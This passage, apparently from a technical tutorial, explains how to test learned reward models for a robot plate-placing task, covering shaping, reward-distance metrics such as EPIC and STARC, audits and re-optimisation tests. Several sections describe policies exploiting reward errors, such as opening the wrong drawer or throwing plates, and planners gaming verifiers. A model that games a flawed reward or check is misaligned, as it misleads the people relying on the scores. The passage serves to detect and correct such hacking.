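This argument works if the task is discounted and continues indefinitely, or if the potential is zero at the end of every episode, because the robot then eventually loses the whole milestone bonus. But practice on a real arm usually stops at a time limit, and Xu and colleagues' sum over a finite run keeps the final potential. Suppose lifting the plate earns a milestone of 0.5 and the episode stops after 80 steps. A robot that lifts the plate and then drops it keeps 0.99⁸⁰ × 0.5, or about 0.22. A reliable grasp that can never fit the slot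 also earns about 0.22. A riskier grasp that leads to a correct placement a quarter of the time, and otherwise misses the plate, earns only about 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.22) = 0.17, where 0.45 comes from the success signal and 0.22 from the milestone. The reward would therefore favor the grasp that never succeeds. Deducting the remaining potential at the time limit removes this incentive, but it also removes the lasting credit for partial progress.

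The guarantee also applies to the best policy, which a robot rarely finds in an hour of practice. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward discourages recovery when a peg jams, because it penalises pulling the peg back to try again. In theory, later rewards offset the penalty, but a partly trained robot may stop pulling back before it discovers them. The shaping does prevent one form of reward hacking, since hovering near the goal or repeatedly approaching it earns no net reward for progress, but the claim that it prevents hacking "by construction" is too strong for other forms.

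### Choosing between them

The main practical differences are in the data each method needs and the work involved in adding a task.

| Method | Recordings | Work for a new task |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | In Xu and colleagues' tests, Open X-Embodiment and five demonstrations of each of 20 tasks | An instruction and some practice |
| RoboReward | 45,072 scored episodes | An instruction |
| Robo-Dopamine | 35 million samples | Adapting the model to the task |
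| Dream2Reward | Successful robot recordings and first-person videos of people | An instruction |
| SARM | Over 200 hours for folding T-shirts, according to Xu and colleagues | Demonstrations with stage labels |
| FLORA | Five demonstrations | Marking the objects and 1 to 8 hours of computing |

FLORA depends on more data than its five demonstrations, because its trackers and language model learned from far larger collections. Xu and colleagues say that large models such as RoboReward and Robometer require task-specific fine-tuning, which can take eight hours. But Lee and colleagues used these models without such fine-tuning, as did Dream2Reward, and the robots' policies still improved. I would choose FLORA for a few tasks with visible objects and a fixed order of steps, and a general model for many short tasks.

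The reward model's speed also matters during practice. RoboReward runs once per episode, so a slow model is acceptable, but the robot gets no reward until the episode ends. Wu and colleagues query their model at intervals and repeat the last reward in between. A robot that drops the plate just after a query may keep collecting the reward for holding it until the next query.

None of these scores measures force. RoboReward's score depends only on the final state, so the gentle and fast plate motions both get 5 if the plate ends up in the slot and looks intact. Its training labels came from a model that was given one frame per second, and Dream2Reward uses four frames per second. At four frames per second, a contact that lasts a twentieth of a second has a one-in-five chance of being captured, and even then the image may not show how hard it was. A hairline crack may not be visible. Near misses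 are usually visible, but a progress label does not record whether the plate passed a centimetre from a glass or well clear of it.

An engineer can add these penalties using other sensors, provided the scales match. If progress from 0 to 1 stands for the 10 points for placing the plate, each hard contact that the force sensor detects should subtract 0.3 and each second 0.05. The gentle motion then scores 0.6 and the fast one 0.2, the same ratio as under the original reward. The progress model supplies only the progress term, so the engineer has to choose the weights for contact and time or infer them from demonstrations that include force readings.

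## Testing the reward on recorded behaviour

A learned reward can score existing recordings, so a team can find many of the reward's errors before the arm moves again. The checks below start with the easiest, which needs a few recordings kept out of training, and end with comparison to a reference reward.

### Plotting the reward over time

The simplest check is to plot the score beside the video for both failures and successes. A progress model's score should fall sharply after the robot drops or spills something, which *Robometer* calls an irreversible failure. It should flatten if the robot stalls, and stay low throughout if the robot smoothly carries out the wrong task.

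Movement that achieves nothing is harder to score. *Grana* (2026) describes a robot that loses a screw, picks up a drill, takes it to the empty hole and puts the drill back. The arm moves for 19 seconds, but the correct progress stays at 6/9 because the screw is still missing. People may disagree about exact values like 6/9, so *Event2Reward* (2026) uses an ordering instead, in which progress must be lower at the moment of a loss than both before the loss and after the recovery.

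Step-by-step plots of a reward learned by IRL can mislead, because the reward may contain potential shaping. It is safer to compare the returns of whole recordings that start from the same arrangement of arm, plate and rack. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that if the starts vary, shaping can make the returns of two rewards look closely related or completely opposed.

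### Agreement with human rankings

Kendall's tau is a common measure of rank agreement. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose people rank 12 plate recordings. If the reward orders 56 of the 66 pairs the same way and 10 the other way, tau is 46/66, or 0.70.

Many papers instead report how well the reward correlates with elapsed time on successful runs, despite the weakness described earlier. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare this measure with stricter ones in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. They labelled 1,117 videos of learned policies on real robots across 52 tasks, and tested 27 reward models. They marked when an achieved condition was lost, and checked whether each model's score fell when true progress fell between samples one second apart.

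| Score | Correlation with time, successful runs | Tau with final completion | Setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time alone | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | – |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 0.26 | 27% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |

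A reward that simply rises with time correlates perfectly with the order of the video frames, even if it ignores what they show. RoboReward almost never detects setbacks, but it is useful for choosing among runs after they end. The highest-scoring tenth of runs contained about twice the share of fully completed runs that a random selection would. VLAC-Cut, whose training data included failures and recoveries, had the best combined score for detecting setbacks among the specialised single-camera models. But in two of the hardest test sets, it gave at least half of the failed runs a final score as high as a typical completed run's. A team should therefore test final scores if it wants to filter recordings, and also test setback detection if it wants to reward every step.

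### A benchmark with errors and recovery

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReSTEP, a dataset of 3,156 runs on one type of robot, totalling about 15.7 hours. The robot either handles parcels or scans and stores medicine bottles. Every run ends in success, but in 263 of them the robot first makes a mistake, such as dropping an object or closing the gripper on nothing, and then recovers.

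Annotators marked the stages of each task and the frames in which something went wrong. The correct progress value rises steadily within a stage and falls during a mistake, no faster than it was rising before. If progress on the plate task was rising by 0.1 per second and had reached 0.6, a two-second mistake would lower it to 0.4. This rule is a convention that lowers progress as much for a two-second fumble as for a two-second drop, so small differences in error on the benchmark mean little.

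Wang and colleagues' model, REMORA, predicts a probability for each possible progress value and outputs the peak closest to its previous estimate. They compared this with using the median of the same probabilities, and with SARM, the stage-based model described earlier. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Parcels (1 of 196 test runs has a mistake) | Bottles (25 of 120 have one) |
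|---|---|---|
| REMORA, nearest peak | 0.011 | 0.033 |
| REMORA, median | 0.011 | 0.060 |
| SARM | 0.018 | 0.035 |

The two versions of REMORA look equally good on the parcel runs, which are almost all smooth, but on the bottle runs one has nearly twice the error of the other. Testing on smooth runs alone would not have revealed this difference. The bottle task also differs in other ways, so mistakes in the runs may not explain the whole gap.

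The benchmark provides less evidence about *training* on smooth demonstrations, because Wang and colleagues trained SARM on the same labelled errors as REMORA. SARM did almost as well as REMORA on the bottles and ordered the frames slightly better (a rank correlation of 0.978, against REMORA's 0.959). The main argument against smooth training data is still the frame-counting problem described earlier, which Zhang and colleagues also raise about evaluation.

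An average over all frames can also hide the reward's errors on the annotated mistakes, because these cover only about 3 per cent of the labelled bottle frames and less than 0.1 per cent of the parcel frames. A team should therefore report the error on the frames with mistakes separately.

### Probing with deliberately bad trajectories

Natural recordings contain few of the most informative failures. Liang and colleagues therefore selected runs in which the usual signs of success are present but the success is not. The same idea gives four probes for the plate task:

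- The gripper approaches the slot, opens and withdraws, but it was empty.
- The robot places the plate neatly in the wrong slot.
- The plate stands in the right slot until the arm knocks it out on the way back.
- The arm hides the slot from the camera, so the image cannot settle whether the plate is in it.

The wrong-slot case is likely to be the hardest of the first three. General vision-language models detected drops much more often than wrong placements, probably because a wrong placement, unlike a drop, looks like progress. Hiding the view also lowered accuracy for nearly every model, and none had a way to report that the view was insufficient.

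If the reward takes joint angles and object positions as input, an engineer can write bad trajectories by hand. If it takes video, recordings of past failures are better tests than edited recordings of successes. For example, a rewound video of a robot putting down a plate shows the plate rising off the counter into the gripper, whereas a dropped plate falls.

### EPIC: comparing two rewards directly

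When a reference reward exists, the team can compare the learned reward with it on individual transitions. A plain correlation won't do, because shaping can change every number without changing the best policy. Gleave and colleagues solved this with Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which first rewrites each reward in a standard, or *canonical*, form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

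S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently. Shaping the reward with a potential Φ subtracts Φ(s) from both R(s, a, s′) and the average of R(s, A, S′). The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. Similarly, the term γR(s′, A, S′) cancels the γΦ(s′) that shaping adds, and the last term removes the remaining constant.

EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the *coverage distribution*, and converts it into a distance:

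D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the distance.

In the S, X, Y example, action a leads to X (reward 1) and action b leads to Y (reward 2). The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the shaping gives Y a potential of 5. We add an end state with zero reward and draw states and actions uniformly. The "frozen" reward stores the shaped values by state and action only, as in the earlier section. The table includes the two transitions that become possible when someone swaps the effects of a and b.

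| Transition | True | Shaped | Frozen | Canonical: true and shaped | Canonical: frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S to X by a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | −1.41 |
| S to Y by b | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.13 | −0.51 |
| S to Y by a | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 1.13 | −5.01 |
| S to X by b | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.23 | 3.09 |
| X to end | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.68 | −0.06 |
| Y to end | 2 | −3 | −3 | −0.68 | −0.06 |

Before canonicalisation, the true and shaped rewards have a correlation of −0.70, although they always favour the same actions. Afterwards they are identical, so their distance is 0. The frozen reward has a correlation of −0.46 with the true one and a distance of 0.85, so EPIC distinguishes the reward that would fail after the swap.

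### Which transitions to compare

A distance between two rewards reflects only the transitions used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues showed this in a simulated maze with a reward they called Mirage. It equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of a wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on transitions from an expert, who never goes near that spot, 0.017 on random movement, and 0.397 on a mixture of the two that got round the wall and then wandered. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all plausible transitions. For the plate, that means mixing good demonstrations with clumsy and partly random runs.

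Gleave and colleagues also prove a bound on how much return the robot loses by following the best policy for the learned reward R̂ instead of the best one for the true reward R:

loss ≤ 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ).

‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K measures how badly the coverage distribution under-represents what the two policies do (K = 1 is ideal). The bound holds even under new dynamics, but it is loose. If every reward is +1 or −1 and γ = 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100, so no loss can exceed 200. Even with K = 1, the bound reaches 200 at a distance of 0.125. In the maze experiments, policies were still good at distances of up to 0.1.

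### What DARD and STARC change

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it evaluates the reward on physically impossible transitions, such as a plate jumping from the counter into the rack. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that learned rewards are inaccurate on such transitions, which lie outside their training data. The paper proposes the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which averages only over next states that can actually follow but requires a dynamics model or a simulator.

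In the example, the frozen and shaped rewards agree on every transition that can happen before the swap, so they lead to the same behaviour. Even when the coverage distribution contains only those transitions, EPIC gives a distance of 0.86 between the frozen reward and the true one, because its averages include impossible transitions. DARD gives a distance of 0 on the same transitions. EPIC is more useful than DARD if someone may change the gripper, but DARD is more useful otherwise.

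Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, go further. Recall the two rewards for standing and slipped plates (4 and −2, or the reverse) that demonstrations could not tell apart. They rank all policies identically under the original dynamics, but DARD can treat them as different. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics don't, because they replace each reward by an average over the possible next states. One version uses

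c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is now the state that follows a in s, and V is the value of each state under R for some fixed policy. The program rescales the results to a standard size and measures the distance between them.

Suppose the fixed policy chooses a and b equally often. Before the swap, both the true and the frozen reward give −0.45 for a and 0.45 for b, so the distance is 0. After the swap, the true reward gives 0.45 for a and −0.45 for b, while the frozen reward gives −4.05 and 4.05. These are exact opposites once rescaled, so the distance is as large as possible.

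STARC distances give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss of true return. If a robot switches to a policy that scores at least as high under the learned reward as its old one, its true return can fall by at most U × (best true return − worst true return) × distance, for some constant U. At least one such switch always lowers true return by at least L times the same product, for another constant L. A small distance is therefore sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. EPIC's bound depends on the size of the reward instead of the range of achievable returns, so it may be too loose to be useful when the best and worst policies have similar true returns.

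These constants hold for only one environment, and the proof assumes finitely many states and actions. Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that no distance can give a lower bound for every environment, because if actions have no effect, a policy trained on even a terrible reward does as well as any other. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the dynamics. A team planning to change the gripper should therefore sample transitions with the new gripper.

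In 49,152 comparisons on small random problems, the version above had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. Estimates are less reliable with continuous states. On a simulated reaching arm, the distance between two equivalent rewards was estimated as 0.90 instead of 0, although the exact negative of the true reward scored higher, at 1.71. Estimated distances like these can rank candidate rewards, but a pass mark based on them would mean little.

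### When nobody knows the true reward

Computing any of these distances requires the true reward, which a robot team usually lacks. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in reward on a large set of human judgements, then comparing rewards learned by cheaper methods with it. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and the learned reward is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true one. But showing that the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward requires some access to the true reward.

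They also suggest learning several rewards with different methods and checking which ones cluster together. Similar results are weaker evidence if the methods share an assumption. For example, five progress models trained on elapsed time may produce similar rewards that all fail to account for hard contacts.

A team can also write a reward for a simulated plate task, generate demonstrations from it and check whether the method recovers that reward. This tests the method, including its choice of inputs, but not the reward it learns from real people. Human comparisons of recordings are usually the best reference available for checking that learned reward.

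### A worked audit of the plate reward

The most important recordings for the plate task are hard contacts that still end in success. Suppose a team has four gentle placements, four placements with hard contacts and four failures. A reward that detects placement but not contact will rank all 32 comparisons with failures correctly. If it ranks the 16 comparisons between gentle and hard placements at chance, its total will be about 40 of 48 correct, or 83 per cent. That is a tau of 0.67, close to the best model in Liang and colleagues' tests. The audit should therefore set a separate requirement for each type of comparison.

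| Recordings | Required result |
|---|---|
| 60 pairs: a gentle placement and one with a hard contact | Gentle one scores higher in every pair |
| 60 pairs: a correct placement and a plate left leaning, in the wrong slot or knocked out again | Correct one scores higher in every pair |
| 20 drops followed by recovery | Progress lower at the drop than before it and after the recovery |
| 20 release motions with an empty gripper | Each scores below every correct placement |
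| 20 failures with the slot hidden from the camera | Each scores below every correct placement |

These numbers are a suggestion, but with 60 pairs, a reward that got 5 per cent of such pairs wrong would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing (0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046). The calculation requires independent pairs, so each recording should appear in only one pair. Comparing 30 gentle placements with 30 hard ones in every combination gives 900 comparisons, but far less evidence than 900 independent pairs.

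The two recordings in a pair should start from the same arrangement, last about equally long and come from the same source. Otherwise the reward could pass because it favours slow motions or responds to whether a person was steering. The team should also run the whole audit with elapsed time as the score, and replace any test that this score passes. Examples of hard contacts can come from old recordings, or an operator can record new ones using a plastic plate. The team uses the force readings to determine which placement was gentler.

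These pairs test whether the reward prefers gentle placement, but not how strongly. With a penalty of 3 per contact and 0.5 per second, avoiding one contact is worth up to six extra seconds. People can compare a clean placement with one that has a single contact but is five seconds faster, and then with one that has a single contact but is seven seconds faster. If they choose the clean placement the first time and the faster one the second, and the reward ranks them the same way, its penalty per contact is between 2.5 and 3.5 (with the time penalty fixed at 0.5). If people can't agree on such choices, the team should set the trade-off openly instead of relying on the learned value.

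A reward that passes the audit has correctly ordered these kinds of recordings, made with this rack and these cameras. The audit doesn't test the reward on a glass that appears in no recording, and an error rate just under 5 per cent would still leave many bad motions with high scores. Those motions may be rare in recordings of people and older policies, but training on the reward will push a policy towards whatever scores highest.

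## Testing the reward by training a new policy on it

In a *re-optimisation test*, researchers freeze the learned reward, train a new policy on it from scratch, and evaluate the policy's behaviour by some means other than the reward. A policy trained this way on guided cost learning's pouring cost got only 34 per cent of the almonds into the cup.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Suppose the arm can also throw the plate at the rack. The throw takes one second, causes three hard contacts and leaves the plate outside the slot, so its true return is 0 − 9 − 0.5 = −9.5. A reward learned from camera images gives the throw 7, because the plate comes to rest near the slot, and scores all other motions correctly. If one recording in 1,000 shows a throw, the average error is 16.5/1,000, or 0.0165. But a policy trained on this reward will throw every plate, because the throw scores 7 and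 the gentle motion scores 6. The policy's *regret*, which is the best possible true return minus its own, is 6 − (−9.5) = 15.5.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) state in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite that paper in *CriticHack* as a reason to test robot rewards under optimisation.

A low average error limits regret if the recordings cover every motion well enough. Let ε be the average error, and suppose every possible motion makes up at least a share q of the recordings. The robot chooses a worse motion only if the errors on that motion and on the best one add up to at least the difference in their true returns, which is the regret. Those two errors cannot add up to more than ε/q, so regret cannot exceed ε/q. With q = 0.001 and ε = 0.0165, the limit is 16.5. Guaranteeing regret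 below 1 would require an average error below 0.001. For an arm with around 10³³⁴ possible command sequences, q is practically zero, so no achievable test error gives a useful limit.

The risk also depends on how strongly the robot selects for high scores. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, study a planner that samples many plans and favours those with high learned returns. They prove that the true improvement over an average plan differs from the predicted improvement by at most

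σ × s.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the reward's error across the sampled plans, and s measures how unevenly the planner weights them. If the planner gives equal weight to the best k of N plans, s = √(N/k − 1). Picking the single best of 256 plans gives s ≈ 16, so if σ is 0.5, a plan that looks 3 points better than average could actually be 5 points worse. This happens if the chosen plan scores 8 points too high and the other 255 scores are exact, an average error of 0.03. Spreading the weight equally over the best 64 plans reduces the possible discrepancy from 8 points to 0.87.

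### Accurate rewards that produced bad policies

*Causal confusion* occurs when a model relies on something that merely accompanies what matters. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes *reward confusion* as the same problem in a learned reward. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied the problem by fitting rewards to 52,326 simulated comparisons per task and then training new policies on those rewards.

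| Simulated task | Test comparisons ordered correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher return than it gave the policy trained on the true reward (277 against 124 for feeding). Training had found behaviour that scored well on the learned reward, so poor training doesn't explain these results. On the half-cheetah, by contrast, the reward learned from the most data gave the policy trained on the true reward a return of 816 and the new policy only 191. Reinforcement learning had failed to find the better behaviour, so the new policy's poor performance was little evidence against the reward.

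In the feeding task, most recordings showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. The learned reward depended on the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of its absolute value, so moving the spoon behind the person's head scored higher than feeding them. In the reaching task, high joint speeds correlated slightly with good performance in the recordings, and the new policy folded the arm and spun it.

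Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped with reaching, but it didn't fix the feeding reward, whose main error involved a relevant input, the spoon's position. Removing a relevant input is worse. When Tien and colleagues hid information about the food from the reward model, feeding success fell from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time with the same limited observations. A plate reward without force readings could fail similarly, even if the policy could learn to place plates gently without them.

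Comparing rewards on the original recordings can also lead to choosing the wrong one. In one feeding experiment, a reward trained on noisy comparisons had a smaller EPIC distance from the true reward on those recordings than one trained on clean comparisons (0.136 against 0.165). On the states that the new policies visited, its distance was larger (0.164 against 0.130).

### Running the test

For the plate task, a team could proceed as follows, first in simulation.

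1. Freeze the reward, including any automatic rescaling of its output.
2. Choose independent measures. A simulator can report the plate's final position and every contact force. Count correct placements, wrong slots, drops and hard contacts separately.
3. Train at least five policies from scratch with different random seeds. Train the same number on a reward computed directly from the independent measures, with the same algorithm and amount of practice.
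4. Run each saved checkpoint for about 100 episodes, and plot the learned score beside the independent measures.
5. Move the rack, change the plates, put a glass on the counter or swap the gripper, and train new policies in each changed scene.
6. Use the learned reward to score a policy known to be good and one that does nothing.

Several training seeds are necessary because a policy trained with only one may not find a flaw in the reward. If each run has a one-in-three chance of exploiting the flaw, there is a 13 per cent chance that none of five runs will exploit it, and a 2 per cent chance that none of ten will.

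The policies in step 3 should start from scratch because a cloned policy begins near the demonstrations, where the reward is most accurate. If the deployed robot will start from a cloned policy, the team should test that starting point too. Tests on a real arm come last and need limits that don't depend on the reward, because a policy that exploits the reward may move unexpectedly.

### Reading the curves

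The clearest sign of reward hacking is a learned score that rises while true success stays flat or falls. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) saw this in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* when they trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, using an untuned vision-language model to detect success. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task in any of the five seeds because the model often signaled success too early.

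A rising success rate can also hide reward hacking. Luo and colleagues trained policies to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, RoboReward or the simulator's own measure of completion. They separately counted failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead.

| Reward | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (percentage points) |
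|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's completion measure | +13.9 | +1.6 |

When some of these policies were run on a real Franka arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent after training on Robometer, but only to 10.0 per cent after training on completion.

Both outcomes became more common because Robometer scored them well above the initial policy's other attempts. On average, it gave that policy's successes 0.64, its wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all its attempts 0.32, so the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. If training keeps the policy close to its starting point, the ideal result multiplies the probability of each attempt by exp(score/β) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. With β = 0.5 and every attempt given its group's average score,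 success rises from 17 to 30 per cent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 per cent, while attempts that achieved little become less common. The measured results were 27 and 25 per cent.

This suggests a check before any training: one can run the initial policy, label its failures by type, and flag the reward if any type scores higher on average than the attempts it could replace. For the plate, one would compare the average reward of wrong-slot placements with that of all attempts. The check correctly predicted the direction in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, seven of them in advance. It needed 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one training run. But it can test only failures that the initial policy already makes, so it would miss the thrown plate if that policy never throws it.

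The curves can therefore have several explanations.

| Learned score | Independent measures | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success rises and no type of failure increases | No hacking found so far |
| Rises | Success stays flat or falls | Reward hacking |
| Rises | Success and one type of failure both rise | That failure scores too high |
| Stays below a known good policy's score | Poor | Policy training failed, so the test is inconclusive |

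### When to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the true return often rises and then falls as training continues on an imperfect reward. It derives a stopping rule that requires a bound on the angle between the learned and true rewards, treated as vectors. Training stops just before the return would start to fall under at least one reward within that angle. This is cautious and may lose some true performance, because the return would still be rising under most of those rewards. The rule is also hard to apply to robots because teams rarely know the angle.

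A team can stop a run when its success rate falls at two successive checkpoints or when any serious type of failure becomes more common than at the start. The team can keep the last good checkpoint but should test it again on new episodes, because the best of 20 noisy results usually looks better than it is. Even if a policy saved before the hacking began works in this kitchen, the reward has still failed the test, because a policy trained on the same reward in another kitchen may exploit the reward's error sooner.

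### Searching harder while the robot works

A robot can also exploit errors in a reward without further training. Some robots sample several possible actions, score each one with a model or program called a *verifier*, and carry out the one with the highest score. The more actions a robot samples, the more likely it is to find one that the verifier scores too highly.

Bakshi and Bose tested this kind of search with rewards learned from human comparisons. One of them compared 300 pairs of recordings of a simulated arm opening a drawer. That person could not tell 55 of the pairs apart, and 97.6 per cent of the other comparisons agreed with the true ranking. The cloned policy opened the drawer in all ten runs. A planner started from the same policy and searched hard for plans with a high learned reward. It had the exact simulator but never opened the drawer in 20 runs. The arm pulled about 10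 cm short of the handle. The failure seemed to come from the 55 undecided pairs, because the planner had to rank such close cases correctly.

*Vision-language-action models* are policies that turn images and instructions into robot actions. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of candidate actions that a verifier scored for one such policy. They built the verifier from a physics simulator instead of learning it. It simulated each candidate for five control steps, then added points for progress and subtracted points for predicted safety violations, with equal weights. They then left the simulated world in which the robot acted unchanged and introduced one of three errors into the verifier: random noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm in each coordinate of the predicted object positions, a simulated arm that responded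 too weakly to commands, or one that responded too strongly.

With the over-responsive arm, raising the number of candidates from 30 to 75 reduced safe completion from 82 to 70 per cent in one group of human-safety tasks and increased violations from 10 to 18 per cent. Each figure covers 50 episodes, so safe completion fell by six episodes, which could be partly chance. With 18 repetitions per task instead of ten, safe completion fell from 77 to 64 per cent, but it stayed above 80 per cent with an error-free verifier.

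This group is not typical, because Khattar and colleagues selected it after seeing the results. Over all 60 task cases and all three errors, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 raised safe completion slightly, from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent, and reduced violations from 10.3 to 9.1 per cent. An exact verifier did better, with 49.8 per cent safe completion and 4.5 per cent violations. The predicted reward in the selected group also fell between 30 and 75 candidates, so this isn't a clear case of the score rising while performance fell. A group of obstacle-avoidance tasks with noisy object positions fits that pattern better. Its predicted reward rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while the reward for the same actions in the exact simulator fell slightly and safe completion fell from 32 to 20 per cent.

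The counts of unsafe actions are more worrying if the verifier is used as a safety filter. Khattar and colleagues reused saved decisions and allowed only actions that the noisy verifier predicted to be safe. The number of selected actions that violated a constraint rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Filtering on the verifier's predictions cannot remove these actions, because it wrongly predicts that they are safe.

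### Cheap scores and trustworthy scores

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 robot verifiers, compares their *availability* (how easy to get, early and frequent the scores are) with their *credibility* (how much a high score reveals about the task). It finds that credibility tends to fall as availability rises. For example, a person's judgement takes a lot of effort to collect but is close to what the task requires. A policy's own confidence takes almost no effort to obtain, but it may only show that a situation looks familiar. Simulation is a partial exception, because a rule that reads contact forces from the simulator is easy to run and exact for the simulated task.

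The survey also found that the evidence on whether robot reward models resist hacking came from each model's own developers, and that no shared benchmark existed. Its literature search ended in early July 2026, before the studies by Luo and colleagues and Bakshi and Bose. Robometer is an example of why independent tests matter. Its developers showed that RoboReward gave high scores to robots acting on the wrong object, but Luo and colleagues later found the same weakness in Robometer.

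Wan and colleagues propose scoring each checkpoint twice, once with the reward used for training and once with a panel of verifiers that the policy never trained on. They take the episodes that the training reward accepts and report the fraction that the panel rejects. They also divide the gain in the panel's score between the first and last checkpoints by the gain in the training reward. If the training reward rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and the panel's score rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the ratio is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, so the panel confirms a fifth of the apparent improvement.

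This is a useful addition where no simulator can provide the true outcome, but the panel must include different kinds of evidence. For the plate, a force sensor and a person inspecting the plates would make a better panel than several camera-based models.

### What can be done about a hacked reward

An engineer can train an ensemble of reward models and lower the reward where they disagree. In Bakshi and Bose's drawer task with 500 simulated comparisons, this raised the average return under hard search from 504 to 801, still below the cloned policy's 898. With the human comparisons, the drawer opened in one run out of ten. Disagreement between the models understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8, because models trained on the same labels share mistakes.

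A penalty for behaviour unlike the demonstrations is meant to keep the policy where the reward is accurate. When Tien and colleagues added a classifier-based penalty, performance got even worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit the classifier too. Luo and colleagues found that optimising more gently only slowed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

Bakshi and Bose had more success by adjusting the strength of the search to the reward's measured accuracy. Their method ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals and finds the share c that the reward orders correctly. It estimates the correlation between learned and true return as sin(π(c − ½)), which is 0 for c = 0.5 and 0.71 for c = 0.75, and searches less when the correlation is low. The planner then succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate-sliding tasks and kept 86 to 94 per cent of the cloned policy's return,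 which is safe but no improvement on the cloned policy. The rankings in this test came from the true return. When the person whose comparisons had trained the reward ranked the proposals instead, the drawer opened in only five of ten runs, so someone else should do the ranking.

In simulation, Luo and colleagues returned every object not named in the instruction to its original place before showing Robometer the final images. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward, and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points during training, about the same as when the true completion measure was the reward. This wouldn't help with a hard contact, or with a plate in the wrong slot, because the plate is the object named in the instruction.

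If the new policy exploits errors in the reward, the team can record its behaviour, have people compare those recordings with better ones, and fit the reward again. Bakshi and Bose spent half of a 500-comparison budget on the planner's behaviour, and the average return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. Adding the penalty for disagreement raised it to 975, about as good as with 2,000 comparisons of ordinary recordings. This was the most effective remedy they tried.

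Repeating this correction doesn't always fix the reward. Tien and colleagues repeated a similar cycle 50 times, adding ten new trajectories each time, but the reward still produced poor policies despite its low test error. Each correction removes the errors that the last policy exploited, but the next policy may exploit others. After every correction, developers have to freeze the reward again and train new policies from scratch. They should also keep some recordings of reward hacking out of the training data to check that the revised reward scores them low.

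## Bounding how badly a policy could do when the reward is uncertain

Even a large set of demonstrations and rankings usually leaves many rewards that fit about equally well. If a policy does acceptably under nearly all of them, an engineer can have some confidence in it without knowing which one is right. Brown and colleagues, who developed Bayesian REX, use the term *high-confidence policy evaluation* for the problem of finding a lower bound on a policy's true return. Given a policy, some demonstrations and a small number δ, the program must find a value that the true return reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, that value is a 95 per cent lower bound.

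### The bound as a low quantile

The calculation starts from rewards sampled from the posterior, each a weighted sum of the same features.

1. Run the policy many times (100 in the Atari experiments) and average its feature counts.
2. Multiply those counts by each sampled set of weights, which gives one return per sampled reward.
3. Sort the returns and report the value that a share δ of them fall below.

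With 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the bound is roughly the 500th lowest return. Financial analysts call this kind of quantile the *value at risk*.

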